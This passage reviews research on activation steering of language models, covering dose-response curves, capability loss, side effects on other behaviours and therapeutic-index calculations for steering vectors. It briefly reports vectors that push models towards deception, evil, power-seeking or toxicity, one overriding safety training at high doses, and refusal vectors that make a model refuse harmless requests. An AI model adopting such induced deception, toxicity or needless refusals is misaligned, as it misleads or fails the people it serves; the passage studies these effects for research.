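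The researchers took the eight most probable next tokens at α = 200 and tracked the probability of each at lower strengths. As strength increased, most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. Many of the tokens suited the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "murderous" and "deadly" for evil. These tokens were selected for their high probability at an extreme strength, so this does not test the theorem across the whole vocabulary. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would become most probable. Those tokens generally had extreme values of M only when the researchers steered the final layer.

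For whole concepts, Gemma 3 12B judged 384 replies at each strength. Most of the curves were roughly sigmoidal. In their appendix the authors describe the prediction as "partially verified (more often true than false)", and they report several kinds of departure:

- Steering early layers gave erratic curves, and the tokens that gained probability often had nothing to do with the concept.
- Difficult concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than easy ones such as joy. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
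- For some layers and concepts, a punctuation mark became the most probable token over part of the range. The text then degenerated, and the concept became rarer before the curve rose again.
- The judge made mistakes. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A more precise prompt with counterexamples removed most of it.

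The choice of judge mattered less, as long as the judge could follow instructions. Three instruction-tuned judges produced similar curves, while a small base model produced unreliable ones.

These curves also score whole replies, whereas the F of Theorem 3.6 is a probability for the next token. The judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being such a word, a 100-token reply has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The judged curve can therefore reach its midpoint at a much lower dose than the token-level curve. At very low probabilities, 384 replies would probably not reveal even a tenfold increase, such as from one token in a million to one in a hundred thousand.

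### Behaviour that peaks and reverses

In the simplified model, the target concept never declines as the dose grows, but in several sweeps of real models it does. In the broadest of these, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits, persona archetypes such as pirates, misaligned behaviours such as deception, public figures such as Marie Curie, and matters of style such as capital letters. They added each vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

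The trait score rose with the steering coefficient, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Steering therefore scored lower than prompting on both measures overall, but these averages don't measure the gap at the coefficient where each trait peaked.

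The results by group are harder to interpret. Steering did slightly better than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the prompted Llama model) and misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4), but much worse on archetypes (67.1 against 88.7) and public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. However, they also report that in the coefficient sweep, archetypes were among the groups with the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower. They don't reconcile the two rankings, so only the poor result for public figures is consistent across both.

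Degeneration explains the reversal. A reply has to be readable before it can express a personality or imitate a pirate. As a rough approximation, the share of replies that display the behaviour is

(share of replies that are coherent) × (share of coherent replies that display the behaviour)

The second factor rises with the dose and the first falls. Suppose that both are logistic with a steepness of 1, with midpoints at α = 4 for the behaviour and α = 8 for coherence. The product is 49% at α = 4, peaks at 78% at α = 6, and falls back to 49% at α = 8. If the midpoint for coherence is 6 instead, the peak is only 53%, even though the behaviour responds to the vector in the same way. The height of an inverted U is a poor measure of efficacy because it also depends on how soon the text breaks down. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds its theory from a similar pair of terms, a gain along the concept's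 direction and a loss in the later layers' ability to decode the activation.

The same breakdown can produce curves of other shapes, depending on the measure. A judge that accepts any related word can keep giving high marks to a reply that repeats "joyful" fifty times, which may be why many of the curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues level off instead of reversing. A measure that counts words can even rise sharply. *Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post on steering three models, reports that steering an early layer of Mistral 7B raised a vocabulary-based formality score by 15.6, far more than any other setting did, although the text was repetitive and degenerate.

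On yes-or-no questions, Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the persona's answer went to 50% at large coefficients, even when the prompt contained many examples. This is expected if the output no longer depends on the prompt. A model that gives "yes" the same probability on every question will match the persona half the time on average, because "yes" is the matching answer to half of the questions.

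In some models, the target behaviour does not reverse before the text breaks down. In the blog post's sweep of Qwen2.5-7B, formality peaked at a relative dose of about 0.04 to 0.055 and then declined as the text degenerated. In Llama-3.1-8B it was still rising at 0.197, the last dose at which the text was coherent. The author attributes this difference to the models' architectures, but it could also reflect the quality of the formality vectors, since each model had only one. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a pattern closer to Llama's. The researchers steered a model towards asking each of seven types of question. For every type, the match with the intended type improved as the coefficient grew, while fluency and formatting deteriorated at high coefficients. The best match was above 0.9 for four of the types and about 0.6 for the least successful.

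An operator searching for a dose can tell from the target score alone that the dose is too high if the score peaks and then falls. If the behaviour keeps increasing until the text breaks down, the operator also needs to measure coherence, because the target score won't fall beforehand.

### Flat curves

If the behaviour doesn't change at any dose, the problem may be the vector rather than the model's resistance to steering. *Same recipe, different curves* describes such a case, in which a formality vector for Mistral 7B had almost no effect in either direction. The positive direction was a weak test, because the unsteered score was already 4.83 on what the author describes as a 0 to 5 scale. In the negative direction, the score had plenty of room to fall but still barely moved.

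The author then extracted the formality vector again from different random subsets of the contrasting examples and compared the results. The three cosines were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, where −1 means opposite directions. A sentiment vector for the same model, extracted from subsets of the same proportion, had an average cosine of 0.95 and did change the model's sentiment, so the failure was specific to the formality vector.

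The vector that the post calls noise may instead have an unreliable sign. Two random directions in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. A value of −0.81 means that the two extractions found nearly the same line but pointed in opposite directions along it. The extraction method uses principal component analysis, which finds a line and leaves the choice of direction to a separate step, so that step may have failed. The vector is unusable either way, but the remedy for an unreliable sign would differ from the remedy for noise.

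The check is limited because the Mistral formality test used subsets of 70% of the examples, and the post gives no figure for 90%. Qwen's formality vector was also unstable at 70%, with a cosine of 0.64, but reached 0.97 at 90%. Some of that increase is automatic, since two 90% subsets share most of their examples. More examples might also have made Mistral's vector more stable.

In Bas and Novak's example of a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose and could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. This is probably because a vector from few examples contains more random error, which adds to the disturbance at every dose without contributing to the behaviour. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation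 with the trait score (−0.05).

A curve can also look flat because the sweep stopped too early. Suppose each unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds of the behaviour, which start at −6, a probability of 0.25%. At α = 1 the probability is 1.8%, so the expected number of occurrences in 384 replies rises from about one to seven. At α = 3 the probability is 50%. Averaging can also hide a response if steering makes the behaviour more likely on some prompts and less likely on others.

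A flat curve is weak evidence about the model until these explanations have been ruled out. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in phi-4-mini-instruct and did not determine why. The model may represent the concept in a way that no single direction captures, it may not represent the concept at all, or their method may have produced a poor vector. Repeating the extraction would help to distinguish the last possibility from the other two.

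## How capability and other behaviours change with strength

The steering coefficient, or dose, controls both the target effect and the damage to capability, but the two need not grow at the same rate. In theory, a small dose changes the target behaviour in proportion to its size, while the damage to the model's overall predictions grows with the square of the dose. Halving a small dose would then halve the benefit and remove three quarters of the damage. Experiments on real models support part of this theory, and also show that untargeted behaviours can shift in proportion to the dose.

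### Prediction loss at small doses

Theorem 3.8 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues describes how steering changes cross-entropy near α = 0. It uses the simplified model behind their sigmoid result, in which steering multiplies each token's probability p(z) by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales. That model has learned its data perfectly, so p(z) is also the true frequency of token z in the given context. Averaging the change in log-probability over those frequencies gives the added loss for one context:

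ΔH(α) = log Σ p(z) exp(αM(z)) − αM̄₀

Here M̄₀ is the average M without steering. The slope of ΔH is the amount by which steering has raised the average M, which is zero at α = 0. The second derivative is the variance of M, so for small doses

ΔH(α) ≈ ½ Var(M) α²

The theorem averages this expression over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. A variance cannot be negative, so a small dose raises the loss whether the coefficient is positive or negative.

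In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80 and M values 3, 2 and 0. The variance of M is 0.85 − 0.41², or about 0.68. The table compares the gain in the target concept (A and B together) with the loss in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

| α | Target probability | Gain in percentage points | Quadratic estimate of the loss | Exact loss |
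|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 3.5 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 |
| 0.2 | 0.274 | 7.4 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 46.7 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 74.7 | 1.36 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 80.0 | 5.46 | 6.05 |

Raising the steering strength from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the loss. Raising it from 2 to 4 adds five percentage points to the target and more than triples the loss. Perplexity rises by 0.4% at α = 0.1 and by about 60% at α = 1.

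The quadratic estimate is too low at α = 1 and stays too low until α is almost 5. Beyond that it is too high, because the exact loss approaches a straight line with slope 2.59. By then token A has nearly all the probability, and each further unit of α makes B and C less likely by a constant factor.

The zero slope at α = 0 depends on the assumption that the model matches its data perfectly. Without that assumption, the slope is the average M under the model minus the average M in the data. Suppose the target concept occurs slightly more often in the data than the model predicts, so that the average is 0.41 under the model and 0.45 in the data. The slope would be −0.04, and the loss would fall until α reached about 0.06 and then rise. The proof covers only a model that matches its data perfectly, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude more generally that "steering necessarily degrades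 global performance".

A weaker version of the argument applies to real models. Adding a constant vector to a layer is equivalent to changing a bias term, and training has already adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the training text. The slope of the loss with respect to steering strength should therefore be small on similar text, but there is no comparable reason to expect a small slope on a particular task or a specialised kind of document.

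The measurements fit this expectation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the added cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model they tested, it formed a U around α = 0 and levelled off at large coefficients of either sign. Accuracy on MMLU also fell as they increased the strength of a vector for evil. They cite Stickland and colleagues (2024), who found that strong steering can reduce a model's performance about as much as halving its pretraining compute.

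### The plateau at very high doses

In the simplified model the loss has no upper limit. In a transformer it does, because of normalisation. Proposition 4.1 starts from the logits of a model steered at one layer:

y(α) = W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

W is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input, so its output stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes. The term αv grows without limit and eventually outgrows both h and R(α). Because the last normalisation removes the length of the sum, the logits approach W · LN(v) for large positive α and W · LN(−v) for large negative α, whatever the prompt.

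Once the output distribution stops changing as steering strength increases, the loss levels off at a high value. A distribution that ignores the prompt can at best match the overall frequency of each token in the language, and one concentrated on words such as "murderous" has a much higher loss. On a four-option test such as MMLU, a model that ignores the question scores about 25%, the same as random guessing. A damage curve therefore flattens at the top because the model has stopped responding to its input, not because it tolerates stronger steering.

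The proposition gives the limit but not the dose at which a model comes close to it. That depends on how large αv is compared with the rest of the residual stream, including whatever the later layers add in response.

### The activation-manifold model

*Why Steering Works* offers a formula for the whole range between these extremes. It starts from the idea that ordinary inputs produce activations in only a small region of activation space, called the activation manifold, and that the later layers have learned to process activations from that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, and a large enough dose moves it off the manifold, so the later layers process it unreliably.

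To separate the target effect from the damage, the researchers pair each query with two matched answers. For a request to review a restaurant, one answer might praise the food and the other criticise it. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, then

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures how much more likely the model is to give one answer than the other, and utility measures how likely it is to give either of them. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the more likely answer, P₊, from 0.03 to 0.018 and that of the other, P₋, from 0.01 to 0.002. The preference log-odds rise from 1.1 to 2.2 even though P₊ has fallen, and the utility log-odds fall from −3.2 to −3.9.

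The split assumes that the model's ability to write a valid answer is independent of the side it takes. The utility measure also counts every other answer as a failure, so a fluent and accurate review in different words lowers utility as much as gibberish does.

The damage enters through a validity function D, which lies between 0 and 1:

D(α) = (1 + (α − a)² / L)^(−q)

The parameter a is the coefficient at which the steered activation lies on the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity declines, and q sets how fast the decline is. Positive and negative coefficients each have their own a, L and q. The two measures then follow

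preference log-odds = (sα + t) · D(α) + b

utility log-odds = t′ · D(α) + b′

where s is the vector's effect on preference per unit of α, and the other letters are constants. Steering affects preference in two ways, by moving the activation along the concept direction and by reducing validity. It affects utility only through validity.

With a, t and b set to 0, L = 25, and q and s set to 1, steering at α = 1 raises the preference log-odds by 0.96 and reduces D to 0.96. The preference log-odds peak at 2.5 when α = 5, where D is 0.5. At α = 20, the log-odds have fallen to 1.2 and D to 0.06. If the same D governs utility, the steerable part of the utility log-odds has fallen by half when preference peaks.

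The measured preference curves generally had three regions: a nearly straight section at small coefficients, a transition, and a section where the curve flattened. Utility was highest near zero, declined on both sides and then levelled off. These patterns appeared in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for a psychopathy questionnaire, open questions about power-seeking and ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark. Direct changes to the weights, scaled up and down in the same way, produced similar curves, so the trade-off is not specific to steering vectors.

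In some sweeps, utility rose slightly as the coefficient moved away from zero. The formula allows for this through *a*, and the researchers suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. Under Theorem 3.8, an imperfectly trained model would produce the same departure from a perfect U.

### What the good fits establish

The curves fit the data closely. R², the share of variation a curve accounts for, was above 0.95 in most cases for preference and at least 0.96 in every case for utility. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula has eight, and many formulas that flexible could follow a smooth curve that rises, bends and flattens.

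A high R² shows that the responses are smooth and that this family of curves can describe them. Because the fitting procedure infers D from the model's outputs and not from distances in activation space, the fit does not show that activations leave a manifold. Similar curves would be expected if strong steering just overwhelmed the prompt's influence.

The preference formula also conflicts with Proposition 4.1 at extreme doses. Under the proposition, the log-odds should approach one constant for large positive coefficients and generally a different one for large negative coefficients. In the formula, αD(α) eventually scales as α^(1 − 2q), so preference returns to b at both ends if q is above ½ and never levels off if q is below ½. The formula is therefore best treated as a description of the tested range.

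As a harder test, the researchers compared curves fitted on training questions with results on test questions. For steering vectors, the utility curves had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other, while R² for the preference curves ranged from −0.14 to 0.99. A negative R² means the curve predicts worse than a flat line at the average. For one direct change to the weights, R² fell to −12.03.

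The damage curve generalized to new questions better than the target curve did, which is useful for anyone who has to set a dose in advance. But the new questions came from the same datasets, and the coefficients covered the same range.

### Training a vector to do less damage

The same analysis led to SPLIT, a method that trains a steering vector instead of computing it as a difference of means. If L₊ and L₋ are the model's cross-entropies on the two matched answers, training minimises

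w₁L₊ + w₂L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers plausible, which protects utility. The third penalises preference log-odds, L₋ − L₊, below a chosen margin θ. The weights w₁, w₂ and γ balance utility against preference.

On AxBench, a judge scored replies from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. In Gemma, vectors trained with SPLIT scored 1.65 overall, compared with 1.56 for RePS, an earlier preference-based training method, and 1.06 for difference-of-means vectors. In Qwen, SPLIT scored 1.65, RePS 1.64 and difference-of-means 1.00.

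Most of the improvement came from using a trained vector rather than an untrained one. SPLIT's lead over RePS in Qwen was under 0.01 on a test of 80 examples. The gap between trained and untrained vectors matters for dosing because some of the side effects attributed to steering come from using a crude direction. A better direction may reduce them at the same target effect.

### Losses in written summaries

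Log-probabilities of prepared answers show little about what a reader would notice. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of the summaries with unscaled difference-of-means vectors, at coefficients from −5 to 5.

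To check their automatic measures, they had a language model rate 250 summaries at each strength on scales from 0 to 1. The ratings below show the effect of steering towards simpler language (positive α) and more complex language (negative α):

| α | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
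| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Simplicity reached its maximum by α = 0.5, and higher doses only did harm. Steering with α = −1 produced most of the achievable increase in complexity and lowered faithfulness and fluency by 0.04 each.

Fluency had fallen by 0.05 at α = 1, 0.53 at α = 2 and 0.71 at α = 5. A quadratic law based on the first loss would predict a loss of only 0.20 at α = 2. The drop in fluency in this test looks more like a sigmoid, with little change up to α = 1, a steep decline between 1 and 2, and a slower one after that. This is compatible with a quadratic rise in cross-entropy, since a text can contain many slightly worse word choices before a judge marks it down.

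The summaries got worse in two stages as the dose increased. The models first invented facts that suited the steering direction, then repeated words associated with it. One article reported that the airline Finnair had to correct its claim that it did not fly over Ukraine. With a sentiment coefficient of 1.5, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that the airline had been "praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This invented claim is fluent, so a measure of repetition or perplexity would probably not flag it.

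Braun and colleagues found that steering sentiment produced more made-up information than steering readability, which concerns style more than content. The ratings in the table therefore probably understate the loss of accuracy for vectors that push a model towards particular claims.

The tolerable dose also depended on the vector. In Llama 8B, similarity to human-written summaries remained stable for sentiment coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5. With the toxicity vector, similarity dropped substantially at coefficients above 1, but toxic language appeared only from about 2, so no coefficient produced toxic summaries of normal quality. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector overcame only at doses that also degraded the text.

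Larger models remained coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly degraded smaller ones. Instructions in the prompt reduced the strength required, and had almost no effect on quality by themselves. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the prompt asked for the same tone, a coefficient of 0.5 was enough. In some tests, adding the prompt increased the damage at a given coefficient, so the advantage came from being able to use a smaller coefficient.

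### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can change behaviours it was not meant to change, even when the model keeps its fluency and benchmark scores. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes many others. They listed 67 assistant behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, using analogies, making minimal code changes and refusing borderline requests. They built a vector for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 52, 52 and 47 vectors, respectively, that reliably shifted the behaviour they were built for.

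For each vector, they found the widest range of coefficients, from negative to positive, at which the text stayed coherent. Text counted as coherent if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and it did not become too repetitive. They sampled four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five coefficients within that range. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the coefficient changed. The side effect is the average slope multiplied by the width of the range. The full matrix of side effects required about 128,000 replies per model.

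Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole steering range, so the change from no steering to the largest dose in one direction is about half as large. The biggest effects were much larger than the median. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control, steering in random directions at 7.5 times the usual coefficient changed scores by only about 0.007.

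A side effect in this sense need not be harmful. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. A vector that makes replies longer also tends to add examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions. About half of the significant effects remained largely intact after the researchers removed this pattern. In the two Gemma models, most effects on safety-related behaviours lay outside the pattern, so checking answer length would not reveal them.

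### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues found that the raw cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two vectors will not interfere, although checking it is a common precaution.

One reason is that the cosine, like any symmetric measure, gives the same prediction whichever of two behaviours is steered, but the side effects can differ. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

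Their alternative treats the steered and the affected behaviour differently. They trained a linear map W on ordinary, unsteered text to predict activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also trained a probe for each behaviour, a vector rⱼ whose product with an activation estimates the judge's score. The predicted effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

which requires no steered text. When they looked at the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it gave the right direction for 68% to 78%, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was right for 50% to 58%.

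The advantage over cosine is smaller on this measure than in the variance figures. Raw cosine gave the right direction for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The new method was better at ranking the behaviours that a vector would affect, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. It also covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists. Ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately than the new method did, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any vector. Unlike the new method, this simpler rule needs measurements from steered text.

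A language model assigned all of these scores. A second judge ranked a subset of the replies in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93). An author also rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge met the preset standard for only four of them. The general extent of side effects is therefore better established than any single entry in the matrix.

In Braun and colleagues' summaries, unrelated properties mostly stayed constant until the text itself degraded. The main exception was that steering towards toxicity made the sentiment more negative, although steering sentiment did not change toxicity. The apparent disagreement with Ong and colleagues probably comes from what each study could observe. Braun and colleagues tracked four properties in texts of prescribed length, which leave a model little room to add examples or advice, while Ong and colleagues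 tracked 67 in open-ended replies.

### Whether small doses are free

Under the quadratic law, small doses offer a better trade-off than large ones. In the three-token example, the first 3.5 percentage points of target probability carry a penalty of 0.0036 nats, while the last five, between α = 2 and α = 4, carry a penalty of more than 4 nats. But the small initial penalty is an average over much larger individual changes.

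At α = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.045 nats when the correct next token is C, about 12 times the average increase. It falls by 0.26 nats when the correct token is A and by 0.16 when it is B. These changes are roughly proportional to α, and they nearly cancel in the average because C is common and A and B are rare. A task that depends mainly on predicting C gets worse without the offsetting gains on A and B. Under the quadratic law, small doses therefore mostly shift accuracy between tokens, and larger doses reduce it overall.

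The side effects that Ong and colleagues measured also change in proportion to the dose. A straight line fit most prompts adequately. Their test rejected it in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and adding curvature improved the fit only slightly. The comparison with metoprolol is weak here because the drug's unwanted effect on the airways becomes important mainly above a certain concentration, whereas these side effects have no evident threshold within the range where text stays coherent. An operator who halves the dose can expect to halve both the target effect and most of the side effects, without improving the ratio between them.

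Their method can miss damage that average cross-entropy would detect. Each range runs from a negative to a positive coefficient, so a behaviour that degrades equally in both directions has a slope of zero and does not appear in the matrix. The capability damage in Theorem 3.8 is symmetric in this way. An evaluation therefore needs both a measure of overall loss and separate scores for the behaviours that matter.

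Benchmark accuracy can also stay constant while individual users get different answers, because some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Counting the changed answers, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did, detects these shifts. A small dose changes a multiple-choice answer only where two options were almost tied, and the number of such questions should grow roughly in proportion to the dose.

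Small losses also add up over a long reply. At a loss of 0.0036 nats per token, a 300-token text would lose about 1.1 nats in total. Steering would then make a text written by the unsteered model about a third as likely, as a geometric mean, although no single token would look unusual.

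## Choosing a strength with a therapeutic index or a capability budget

An operator who has curves for a vector's target effect and its damage across the full range of coefficients still needs a rule for weighing one against the other. A therapeutic index divides a harmful dose by an effective one. A capability budget fixes the largest acceptable capability loss in advance, and the operator then takes the coefficient with the strongest target effect within that limit. The index can show which of two vectors leaves more room for error, but the operator needs the budget to choose a coefficient.

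### Calculating a therapeutic index

The therapeutic index of a steering vector is the ratio TD50/ED50, where ED50 can be defined as the dose at which half of the replies show the target behaviour, and TD50 as the dose at which half show damage. The operator measures both shares at the same series of doses, interpolates to estimate TD50 and ED50, and divides the first by the second. The unit of dose cancels, so raw coefficients and relative doses give the same index. The operator also has to decide what counts as damage. The quadratic law of Taimeskhanov and colleagues provides no natural threshold for this, because the loss it describes grows smoothly from zero.

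Both curves must come from the same intervention. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) first tested a vector on MMLU, a common benchmark, by adding it only at the last token position. MMLU requires a single pass through the model, so the vector acted once per question, and accuracy stayed flat at every coefficient. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and the vector acts at each new token. Their first MMLU curve would have given no TD50 for the index, so the vector would have looked harmless.

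The appendix of *Genesis Steering* contains enough detail for a real calculation. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built vectors that make a model refuse requests and added them to Tülu-3-8B, an open model with public training data. They steered the last prompt token and every generated token. One test used 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca instruction set, of which the unsteered model refused 1%. Refusal is easy to recognise and starts near zero, so the dose-response curve is easy to read, although nobody wants a model to refuse such requests. A judge model labelled each reply, and the researchers also recorded the share of degenerate replies, which repeated themselves or ended in a loop.

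The table shows two of their vectors, one from a pool of seven safety datasets and the other from WildGuardMix, a single dataset in that pool. Neither vector produced any off-topic replies on this test.

| Dose | Pooled vector: refused | Pooled vector: degenerate | WildGuardMix vector: refused | WildGuardMix vector: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
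| 6 | 99% | 9% | 99% | 39% |
| 8 | 95% | 81% | 99% | 99% |

For the pooled vector, refusals pass 50% between doses 4 and 6, and degenerate replies pass 50% between doses 6 and 8. Straight-line interpolation gives

ED50 = 4 + 2 × (50 − 40) / (99 − 40) ≈ 4.34

TD50 = 6 + 2 × (50 − 9) / (81 − 9) ≈ 7.14

The index is 7.14/4.34, or about 1.65. The same steps yield an ED50 of 3.77, a TD50 of 6.37 and an index of 1.69 for the WildGuardMix vector.

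That difference is too small to rank the vectors. With 100 prompts, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the doses in the table are two units apart. Interpolating along a logistic curve instead of a straight line gives indices of 1.74 for the pooled vector and 1.60 for WildGuardMix, which reverses their order.

The index also depends heavily on the prompts. Bodin and colleagues tested the pooled vector on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The unsteered model already refused 16% of the XSTest requests and 46% of the OR-Bench requests, so ED50 here is the dose that raises the refusal rate halfway from that baseline to 100%. The index is about 3.3 on XSTest and 6.5 on OR-Bench, compared with 1.6 on Alpaca. The vector breaks the text at about the same dose on all three, with a TD50 close to 7, but the model starts refusing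 suspicious-looking requests at a much lower dose.

### Which replies count as an effect

At dose 8, the pooled vector made the model refuse 95% of the Alpaca requests, but 81% of its replies were degenerate. At least 76% of the replies were therefore both refusals and degenerate, such as an apology repeated until the token limit. Intact refusals made up 40% of replies at dose 4, about 90% at dose 6 and between 14% and 19% at dose 8. Counting only these refusals gives the target curve the same inverted U shape as in sweeps of personality traits.

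Counting broken replies can distort the calculation more seriously when ED50 is the dose that produces half of the largest observed effect. Bhandari and Wade steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards longer reasoning. Their software took the length farthest from the baseline as the maximal effect. At very high coefficients every reply failed and the software recorded a length of zero, which it then used as the maximum in three of the four models. Every estimate of the half-maximal dose fell between the last working dose and total collapse. Steering appeared to reduce GSM8K accuracy by an average of 8 points where fewer than 5% of replies failed at the neighbouring doses, and by 53 points where at least 30% did. To correct this, Bhandari and Wade drop every dose at which more than 10% of replies fail before looking for the maximum.

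Defining the ED50 as the dose that gives half of a vector's own maximum effect can also make a weak vector look useful, which an absolute threshold avoids. Bodin and colleagues tested a vector built from the refusal examples of Contrastive Activation Addition, with activations averaged over the answer. On Alpaca it reached only 24% refusals at dose 8, so it has no ED50 if the threshold is half of all replies. But it reaches half of its own maximum at a dose of about 5.9. Since fewer than half of the replies were degenerate at dose 8, its therapeutic index would be above 1.3, even though the vector mostly fails to produce refusals.

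The damage threshold for that vector depends just as much on how damage is defined. At dose 8, 39% of the steered replies were degenerate and 15% were off-topic. TD50 lies beyond the tested range if only repetition counts as damage, but including fluent, off-topic replies could raise the total to as much as 54%, which would put TD50 just inside the range.

### Why a ratio of medians can mislead

Two vectors with the same index can differ enormously in the harm they do at a useful dose, because the index ignores the slopes of the curves. Suppose that ED50 is 1 and TD50 is 4, so the index is 4, and that both curves follow the Hill formula with slope n. The dose that affects 99% of prompts is then

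ED99 = ED50 × 99^(1/n)

and the dose that damages 1% of them is

TD1 = TD50 / 99^(1/n)

Dividing the second by the first gives a stricter ratio:

TD1/ED99 = (TD50/ED50) × 99^(−2/n)

| Slope n of both curves | ED99 | TD1 | TD1/ED99 | Share damaged at ED50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.25 | 1.27 | 0.0015% |
| 4 | 3.15 | 1.27 | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9.95 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 6% |
| 1 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 20% |

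The therapeutic index is 4 in every row, but the risk of damage at an effective dose depends on the slope. With a slope of 8, any dose between 1.78 and 2.25 works on at least 99% of prompts and damages at most 1%. With a slope of 1, the dose that works on half of the prompts damages 20% of all prompts, and the dose that works on 99% damages 96%.

Toxicologists use a version of the stricter ratio for lethal doses. *Comparative therapeutic index, lethal time and safety margin of various toxicants* gives the margin of safety as LD1/ED99, where LD1 is the lethal counterpart of TD1. In a steering experiment with 100 prompts, 1% is a single prompt, so TD1/ED99 is hard to estimate. TD10/ED90 is easier to estimate and still reflects the slopes of the dose-response curves.

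With straight-line interpolation of the Alpaca results, TD10/ED90 is about 1.06 for the pooled vector and 0.81 for the WildGuardMix vector. The WildGuardMix vector has the higher therapeutic index under the same interpolation, but its damage curve starts to rise earlier. At dose 6, where no interpolation is needed, both vectors bring refusals to 99%, but intact refusals make up about 90% of all replies with the pooled vector and about 60% with the WildGuardMix vector.

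Farinde's definition, the minimum toxic concentration divided by the median effective concentration, has the opposite weakness, because a single accident can determine the result. The pooled vector's first degenerate reply appeared at dose 2, which would give an index of 0.46, but it was the only one in 100 replies at that dose, and there were none at dose 4.

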